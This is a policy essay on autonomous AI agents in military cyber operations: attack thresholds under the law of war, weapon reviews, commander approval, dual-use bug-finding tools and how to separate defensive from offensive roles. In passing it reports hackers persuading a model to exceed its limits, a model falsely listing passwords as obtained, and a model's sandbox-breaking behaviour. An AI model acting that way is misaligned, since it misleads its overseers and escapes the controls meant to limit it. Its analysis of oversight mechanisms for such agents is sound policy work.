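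Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. These included choosing the targets, approving the move from scouting to breaking in, and deciding what data to take. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Some passwords the model listed as obtained didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

The hackers had therefore automated the labour but made the main decisions themselves. They were also spying, where a false claim about a password wastes some time, whereas in sabotage a similar error about what a server does could shut down a hospital.

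AI has become considerably more capable since then. Seven months after the disclosure, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the most advanced models would fundamentally reshape cyber operations within months. Before the warning, a model in a controlled evaluation had combined several flaws to get through simulated company networks. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) describes agents that now plan, order and carry out complex tasks in both defence and offence. A state repeating the 2025 campaign today could probably leave out most of those human decisions, though whether it should is partly a legal question.

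### When a cyber operation is an attack

The law of armed conflict applies only during armed conflict. Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, two officers who teach at the Netherlands Defence Academy, assume that most offensive cyber operations take place in peacetime. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), they explain that human rights law and other peacetime rules govern such peacetime operations. Even in war, the most demanding rules cover only "attacks", which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether in offence or defence.

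Governments and lawyers disagree about which cyber operations are violent in this sense. The law professor Rain Liivoja sets out the range of views in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). The narrowest view with public support counts only injury, death and physical damage, and each broader view adds to that list. The table applies four views to things an agent might do.

| What the agent does | Physical harm only | Also damage that needs new parts | Also any disabling of a system | Also loss of data |
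|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a file | No | No | No | No |
| Deletes records but leaves the computer working | No | No | No | Yes |
| Disables a computer until someone reinstalls its software | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Disables a controller until someone replaces a circuit board | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a centrifuge break apart | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Stuxnet's damage to the centrifuges would be an attack under every view, while the 2025 spying campaign would not be one under any of them. Most of ECHOTRIBBLE's aims, such as temporarily disabling a target or deleting something from it, fall in the disputed rows. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual favoured the second view, and Ukraine has recently taken a similar position. More states have begun to treat data as an object that an attack can damage. According to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed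 Conflict* (2025), by the US Army lawyer Emily Bobenrieth, the American test is whether the effects would count as a use of force if physical means had caused them. That test leaves it unclear whether briefly disabling a server would be an attack.

Pouw and Pijpers imagine two states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware cripples military systems, and the effects spread to civilians. One state regards this as an attack and has to apply the rules on targeting, while the other does not and considers itself free of them. Pouw and Pijpers fear that such disagreements will encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold for an attack.

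With an agent, the operators may not know which side of the threshold their operation will fall on. If the agent can choose between deleting a file and wrecking a controller, its choice effectively determines which rules should have applied. Operators could avoid this by treating the mission as an attack from the start whenever the agent can cause that much harm.

### What the law asks of the attacker

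Three duties matter most once an operation counts as an attack. Distinction requires the attacker to target only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires the people planning or deciding on an attack to take practical steps, such as doing everything feasible to verify the target and choosing methods that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

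Verification is difficult on a network even for people. A server's address reveals little about who uses it, the same machine may serve an army and a bank, and its users may have disguised themselves. An agent might learn more than a planner could because it can inspect the network from the inside. But it would then have to judge what it finds, and judgments of proportionality are especially difficult to delegate. The agent can count the accounts on a server, but it would need information about what the commander hopes to gain to weigh their loss against a military advantage.

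The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a "digital emblem" to mark the computers and networks of protected medical services, which could make them easier for an autonomous agent to identify. NATO's cyber defence centre tested a version in an exercise in 2025. Software could check for the emblem without alerting anyone, and would probably do so more reliably than a tired operator. The emblem would cover only medical services that already have special legal protection, so a water utility would not have one.

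The law also bans weapons that an attacker can't aim at a military objective or whose effects the attacker can't limit to that objective. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), by Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano, gives the example of a tool that strikes everyone who visits a website, soldiers and civilians alike. An offensive agent could be unlawful if it spreads and causes damage in ways nobody can confine, but choosing its own route would not by itself make it unlawful.

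### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its own policy requires a legal review when the military acquires a cyber weapon. So although ECHOTRIBBLE doesn't need the senior officials' review in the directive on autonomous weapons, it probably does need a legal review. Some tools might not need one, because the Pentagon's law of war manual says that not every cyber capability is a weapon. The Army could plausibly argue that a tool that only maps networks isn't a weapon, but it could hardly argue this about a tool whose purpose is to disable targets.

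A bigger difficulty is that a review covers the weapon as it was when the lawyers saw it. The Tallinn Manual calls for a new review after significant changes but not after minor ones. An agent may write new code for each machine it meets, and the company behind its model may update the model every few months. If lawyers had to review every new piece of code, the agent would be no faster than a human team, but if they reviewed none of it, the original review would cover little of what the agent does.

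One answer is to review the limits on what the agent may write and do, and to test whether it stays within them. Reviewers would have to repeat the review whenever someone retrains the model or gives it new tools. If a system applies the rules on targeting itself, Vestner and Borgesano want reviewers to test it against those rules. They point to Germany, which combines reviews of cyber tools with the planning of each operation. This suits agents because the risk depends so much on the network they enter. But reviewers would still rely on tests, and Vestner and Borgesano acknowledge how hard it is to build a realistic copy of the systems an agent will meet.

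### Whether approval at launch is enough

The duties to take precautions fall on people, but the law does not require a person to approve the final step. A commander who fires a missile at a distant radar can meet those duties before launch, even though nobody can recall the missile. If there had been a war, Stuxnet's planners could have done the same, because they knew what it would damage and what else was nearby.

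Approval at launch works in these cases because the commander can foresee what the weapon will do. With an agent, how much the commander can foresee depends on the orders. If the commander names a server in a network that intelligence officers have studied, approval at launch may well be enough. If the orders are to disable anything that supports the enemy's air defence, the commander is approving a description of possible targets, and nobody has verified a specific target or weighed the harm to the civilians who depend on it. The agent would make those judgments, but the commander would remain responsible for them.

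The commander's duties also continue after launch. Bobenrieth reports that a September 2025 panel of lawyers expected commanders to watch for signs that an AI system was behaving in unintended ways, and to decide in real time whether using it was still lawful. A commander can't do this with an agent that hides inside an enemy network and rarely reports back.

A defender of such agents could reply that the law demands only what is feasible. If no report can get out, nothing becomes apparent to the commander, so there is no duty to cancel the attack. This argument is reasonable when the enemy has cut the link, but much weaker when the attacker designed the agent not to report, because the choice of weapon is itself subject to precautions. A commander who could have used an agent that reported more, or one with a narrower task, would need a good reason not to.

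In the Modern War Institute article, Burak Oktenli proposes building the commander's authority into the system itself. A mechanism outside the AI model would check whether the agent has permission for each action, so that nobody could persuade the agent to exceed its limits, as the hackers did in 2025. Before a serious action, the agent would pause for a set time and abort if no approval came. Low-risk actions would need no approval. Oktenli also warns against checking steps only one at a time, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious damage.

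In a network with no outside link, the agent could never receive approval and would always abort. The commander could avoid this by approving a named target in advance and having the mechanism block everything else. The agent would then be free to find its own way to that target, and would stop if the target had moved or turned out to be something different. This would exclude the fleeting targets DW wants to reach. To protect Anderson's water utility, the mechanism would also have to stop the agent from changing or shutting down anything on the machines it passes through. It would allow exceptions where the agent couldn't otherwise get past, and any of these could stop the pumps.

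## Why defensive and offensive roles are hard to separate

The controls that would keep an offensive agent away from a utility's pumps would also work for a defensive agent that searches the utility for weaknesses. The two agents might be the same software with different orders. Officials who would allow autonomy only in defence therefore need a way to tell the roles apart, and examining the software would be of little help.

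### Finding a flaw serves both sides

Brumley, whose team won DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, compared a flaw in a program to a weak lock. Whoever finds it can fix the lock by writing a patch, or make a key by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Much of the work is finding the flaw, which is the same task for defense and offense.

The contest rewarded both uses. In the final, seven automated systems each ran copies of the same programs. Without human help, they had to find flaws, patch their own copies and attack their opponents' copies. A system's score for each program in each round was

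availability × security × evaluation.

Availability fell if a patch slowed the program or broke one of its functions. Security was 2 if no opponent had broken in and 1 if any had. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2, rising with the share of opponents the system had broken into. Because the three scores were multiplied, a system that kept out all six opponents and broke into all of them could score four times as much as one that did neither. A patch that cut a program's availability by more than half lowered the system's score, even if it kept every opponent out.

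Brumley said there was "no difference" between the technology for offence and for defence. Walker, who ran DARPA's contest, agreed that all computer security technologies are dual-use, and DARPA kept the contest off the internet for that reason. Both men still expected such tools to help defenders more, because the people who write a program can search it for flaws before anyone else has a copy. That argument works well for new software, but armed forces also run a lot of old software that they didn't write and that attackers can study too.

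The 2016 systems worked on simplified programs. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper from DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, explains that this contest used real open-source software of the kind that healthcare and energy systems depend on. Competitors also no longer attacked each other. In the August 2025 final, seven systems built around language models searched for planted flaws for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws.

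The contest's scoring favoured defence. A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw earned at most two because, as Zhang, Park and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2026), a patch saves developers more work. But the contest still required attack skills. A system proved a flaw by finding an input that made the program misbehave, for example by crashing. It then used the crash to locate the cause and test its patch. Zhang and colleagues found that patching got much worse when the crash gave few clues. Three of the seven systems also tried to patch flaws they had not managed to trigger, but they submitted few of these patches because they were more likely to be wrong. A tool that refused to trigger flaws would be safer to release but worse at repairs.

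An attacker who causes a crash still has to turn it into control of the machine, so a developer could build a tool that stops at the crash. That limit would have been more useful in 2016 than it is now, when Auto Exploit and similar systems can write a working attack in minutes.

Better AI may also help attackers sooner than defenders, because attack software can confirm that a break-in worked, while a patch can stop the crash and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues ran two general patching tools on the contest's flaws and had experts check every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 38% of one tool's patches and 46% of the other's. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The more accurate contest systems still got roughly one patch in five or six wrong. Newer models probably do better, but a military that lets software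 patch its fuel system unattended would still want someone to check the result, while an attacker doesn't need anyone to check whether a break-in worked.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. DARPA had announced 18 flaws and 11 patches just after the final. The organisers reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, but a less scrupulous owner of the same systems could have kept them secret for use in attacks.

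Anyone can now be that owner, since DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems. By March 2026 the teams had used them to find 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, warned that attackers could gain from the same tools. Defenders may be slower to use them because they need permissions that attackers don't. Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure, partly because interested companies could not get the necessary permissions.

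### Attempts to split the tools

Developers have tried to keep the defensive half of this technology and remove or restrict access to the rest. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to remove offensive skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking material about cyberattacks out of its training data. Anyone can download this model's weights (the numbers that make it work). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the company's previous model, K3.

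The cut doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker with several flaws to choose from would hardly notice. If the chances of success were independent, the released model would exploit at least one of three flaws with a probability of

1 − 0.19<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.993,

compared with 0.999 for the other version. Most of the improvement over K3 survived the cut, probably because it came from better programming in general, which is what Moonshot was selling. Whoever downloads the model can also train it on the missing material, and nobody can recall it.

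Moonshot, however, aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own figures it succeeded, because DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%. Removing the material slightly limited what Moonshot added to attackers' options, but did not produce a model that can only defend.

Anthropic instead gives different users different levels of access. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Fable's filters block penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and the writing of exploits, and pass such requests to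 an older model. On a test of 1,829 published flaws, Mythos rediscovered 89.6%.

Large business customers who have not been through the application process can still use Mythos inside a product that scans code for flaws. This limits what Mythos can be used for as well as who can use it. It is probably safer than open access, but a list of flaws can also help an attacker if the same code runs on other people's computers.

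The filters must classify requests by their wording, and a server's owner may use the same wording as a thief. Poireault reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) that stronger filters in an earlier version caught more harmless coding and debugging. The version released in November blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the one before it, and Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust.

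Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes early restricted access as a temporary window in which defenders could fix flaws before similar models reached malicious users. That is a sensible use of a few months' lead, but it does much less to separate defensive from offensive roles inside a government, because a defence ministry that qualifies as a defender may also run offensive operations.

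Governments had similar trouble with export controls. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to restrict tools for making and running "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that the wording also covered their own work, such as sending a sample attack to the affected product's maker. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to incidents. The controls became more workable once they were based on how people used the software as well as on its capabilities.

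### Defending in foreign networks

Defenders also sometimes operate outside their own networks. In its 2018 cyber strategy, the Pentagon committed to "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source. US Cyber Command calls its version of this approach persistent engagement: staying in constant contact with adversaries instead of waiting for them to attack. The argument is that a force that waits at its own boundary gives attackers time to prepare and as many attempts as they like.

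On the day of the November 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that had spread political messages in the United States under false identities. President Trump confirmed the operation in 2020. The operation was meant to protect an election, so American doctrine could treat it as a response action. But it also disabled a foreign company's systems without permission, so a Russian official could reasonably call it an attack.

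An officer who allows machine decisions for any defensive purpose would therefore allow a software agent to work in networks in St Petersburg. Persistent engagement also creates pressure to use such agents. A force that enters foreign networks a few times a year can have an officer approve each step, but a force in constant contact with several adversaries will want software to do more of the work.

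In "hunt forward" operations, American teams search another country's networks for intruders at its government's invitation. One team worked in Ukraine from December 2021 until shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion. The invitation makes these cases easier by removing the complaint about sovereignty, but the visitors still don't know the network as well as its owners do. An agent that isolated a computer in Kyiv might stop trains without any American officer knowing why. The visitors could let the agent search by itself and leave it to their hosts to isolate computers.

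### How a defensive intrusion looks to its target

Another problem for an uninvited defender is that the other side doesn't know the intrusion is defensive. In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm in response. The American scholar Ben Buchanan argues that hacking creates a particularly awkward version, which he calls the cybersecurity dilemma.

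A serious cyberattack takes preparation, so a state that wants the option of attacking has to break into its adversaries' networks early. Buchanan argues that a state that wants only to defend itself also has reason to break in, because it can learn which tools its adversaries are building and whom they plan to attack. Even if the government that discovers the intruder correctly guesses whether the intruder's purpose is attack or defense, the intruder can later use the same access for the other purpose. The cautious response is to assume that the intruder is preparing an attack, and perhaps to break into the intruder's networks in return.

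According to Dutch press reports from 2018, Dutch intelligence officers got into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, in 2014 and could watch the feed from a security camera outside the group's room. When the hackers broke into the US State Department later that year, the Dutch warned the Americans. The intrusion evidently helped an ally's defence, but a Russian officer who discovered a NATO member's spies in the network would have had no way to rule out sabotage.

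A calculation with invented numbers shows how little an inspection may settle. Suppose a government finds an intruder in the network that controls its railways, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the intruder is preparing an attack. Suppose also that half of such attackers would already have planted destructive code, and that only 1% of other intruders would. If the government searches and finds no such code, the chance that it faces an attacker falls to

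(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.99) ≈ 0.11.

A clean search is less reassuring when an intruder has an AI agent in the network. The agent could write the destructive code when the order came, so the intruder would have less reason to plant it beforehand. If only 5% of attackers planted code early, a clean search would leave the chance at about 19%, almost where it started. Agents that can improvise may therefore make the dilemma worse even when their owners use them only to watch.

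The target can still infer something about an intruder's purpose from which network it entered. In February 2024 American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that had infected old routers, was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a crisis. Part of the evidence was that the networks it had entered, including those of water and energy companies, had little value for spying. China denies involvement. By the same reasoning, an intrusion into a server that hackers use to launch attacks looks more defensive than one into a power grid. A state that wants others to believe its intrusions are defensive could stay out of power grids, although it would lose the option of attacking them quickly.

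### One command for both missions

The same people often oversee both kinds of operation. When the United States set up Cyber Command in 2010, it put the director of the National Security Agency in charge. That agency both spies on foreign networks and helps protect American ones. The roles are more distinct at lower levels. The command originally planned 133 teams, including 68 to protect networks and 27 to attack in support of military commanders abroad. A member of a protection team ordinarily has neither the authority nor the access to attack.

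Knowledge of a software flaw is hard to keep within one team, and defenders need the flaw fixed while attackers need it to stay open. The National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, with a tool called EternalBlue, and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, WannaCry, a malicious program that the United States blames on North Korea, used the tool to spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England. Telling Microsoft earlier would have protected many of those computers, but it would also have ended a source of intelligence that was by all accounts very productive.

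American and British officials decide which software flaws to disclose through formal procedures developed when skilled people found flaws slowly. If a model finds thousands, a committee can't discuss each one, so officials will have to set a rule and probably let software apply it. Keeping a flaw secret affects everyone who uses the program, so it would be safer to let the software disclose flaws by default and require a person to approve each exception.

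Agents can also move between missions more easily than people. A soldier who transfers from a protection team to an attack team needs training and a new posting, while an agent may only need to be copied and given a new goal and different permissions. Army Cyber Command already has agents that attack its own systems to test them, and it is seeking agents for offensive missions under ECHOTRIBBLE. Breaking into a test network requires much the same skills as breaking into an enemy's, though no public source seems to show that the command has moved an agent from one job to the other.

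France separates the roles more firmly on the civilian side. Its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reports to the prime minister's office and has no offensive mission, so a company can report a flaw to it with less fear that the state will exploit it. But France's military cyber command handles both defence and attack. Separating civilian agencies helps the public trust the defenders, but it does not settle how much autonomy the armed forces should give machines.

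### What separation would cost

Keeping the roles apart makes defence worse in some respects. Defenders learn from attackers, which is why organisations pay people to break into their own networks. A defensive agent that had never attempted an attack would probably miss signs that an experienced attacker would recognise. The Dutch had to break into a Russian network to be able to give their warning, and the AI Cyber Challenge systems relied on triggering flaws in order to repair them.

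Filters on tools can also hinder legitimate users. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June announcement, acknowledged that the company's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A large bank that hits such a filter can apply for the unrestricted version, but a rural hospital with one technician may not know that it can apply. A criminal can avoid the filters by downloading an open model.

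Separate organisations also need more skilled staff, who are scarce, and the organisations can interfere with each other's work. A defender might shut down a rented server without knowing that a colleague from the intelligence service was using it to watch the intruder.

These are good reasons to share knowledge, but most don't justify sharing permissions. An offensive team can teach defenders how it would get into the naval base, or lend them an agent for testing, without anyone allowing the base's defensive software to attack an outside server. The Dutch case is different because the defenders needed the access itself, but that was a long, deliberate spying operation in which people had plenty of time to make the decisions.

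### Where a line could go

Officials could separate the roles by the network, by the effect, by the authority behind the action, by the tool or by the intent.

| Dividing line | What it catches | What it misses | Could an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network boundary | Any action in a stranger's network, including spying | Harmful mistakes at home | Partly, because the stranger may detect the intrusion |
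| Effect | Deleting, disabling and destroying | Spying, and access that makes later damage possible | Often, but only after the damage |
| Authority | Actions that nobody had the power to order | Harmful actions under a broad order given in advance | No, because the orders are usually secret |
| Tool | Programs with no use except damage | Dual-use tools, which include most of the important ones | Rarely, because software is easy to copy and hide |
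| Intent | Attacks that the planners know to be attacks | Sincere defence that harms bystanders | No, except by inference from the choice of target |

In the case of the naval base's rented server, whether the defending software may act alone depends on the criterion chosen. The software is meant only to delete the intruder's files, so judged by intent, this is defence. The tool doesn't settle the matter, since ordinary administrators' commands can delete files. A commander could have authorised the deletion months earlier in an order covering all such servers. Only the criteria of network boundary and effect would clearly stop the software from acting alone.

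A line based on effect and a line drawn at the network boundary lead to different decisions when the software only reads the intruder's files. Reading them has almost no effect, so the first line would allow it, though the target might take it for espionage or sabotage. The network boundary would stop it. Inside the base, the boundary would let the software shut down the fuel server, and only a line based on effect would require approval first.

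Intent is the weakest basis for limiting a machine, because software has only the purpose its operators write down, and they can label almost any operation defensive. American doctrine still uses intent to distinguish response actions from offensive operations, with good reason, since intent affects which orders and laws apply. Authority is a more useful basis because it identifies a person who answers for the action, although it does not show whether that person considered the particular target.

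None of these lines between defence and offence would be a good basis for an arms control treaty at present. The Chemical Weapons Convention can ban weapons partly by purpose, even though industry uses some of the same chemicals, because inspectors can visit factories and measure quantities. An inspector who examined a software agent in a defensive role would learn little about a copy on another computer or the permissions someone might give the agent the next day. Governments would also hesitate to show inspectors software that reveals which security flaws those governments know about.

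### Using a blurred boundary anyway

A common reply is that a boundary can be useful even if some cases don't fall clearly on either side, and that rules can settle those cases. Most of what defensive software does is easy to classify. A program that blocks a known virus on an Army laptop is acting on the Army's own machine, while a program that deletes files on a rented server abroad is not. Doubtful cases, such as those involving a contractor's cloud service or an ally's ministry, are a small share.

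A commander can settle those cases beforehand by listing the networks where software may act alone and treating every other network as foreign. When the commander is unsure about a network, leaving it off the list is usually the better choice, as long as somebody is on call to answer quickly. An attack on a wrongly omitted contractor's network may do more damage while the software waits for an officer, but if a stranger's network is wrongly included, the software may disable something whose importance nobody knows.

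Engineers can enforce such a list without relying on the agent to judge whether an action counts as defence. They can give the agent passwords only for the listed networks and use a separate firewall to block its connections to anywhere else. They could not enforce a rule about intent this way, because a firewall cannot detect an action's purpose. Even with the list, engineers would still have to restrict what the agent may do inside the listed networks.

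The list of networks a force is assigned to protect could grow, though. A government might add private power companies, then ports, then its allies' networks, and each addition would extend what the software may do alone. Some additions would be reasonable, and each would require someone to make and record a decision. A parliament or an inspector could examine those decisions more easily than a gradual change in what officers mean by "defensive", for example by asking whether the force knew the new network well enough.

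The rule would also bind only the side that adopts it. A rival can't see the list, and a promise that software won't act alone in its networks offers little reassurance while people continue to break into them. The rule would mainly benefit the hospitals, hosting companies and other bystanders whose computers attackers hijack.
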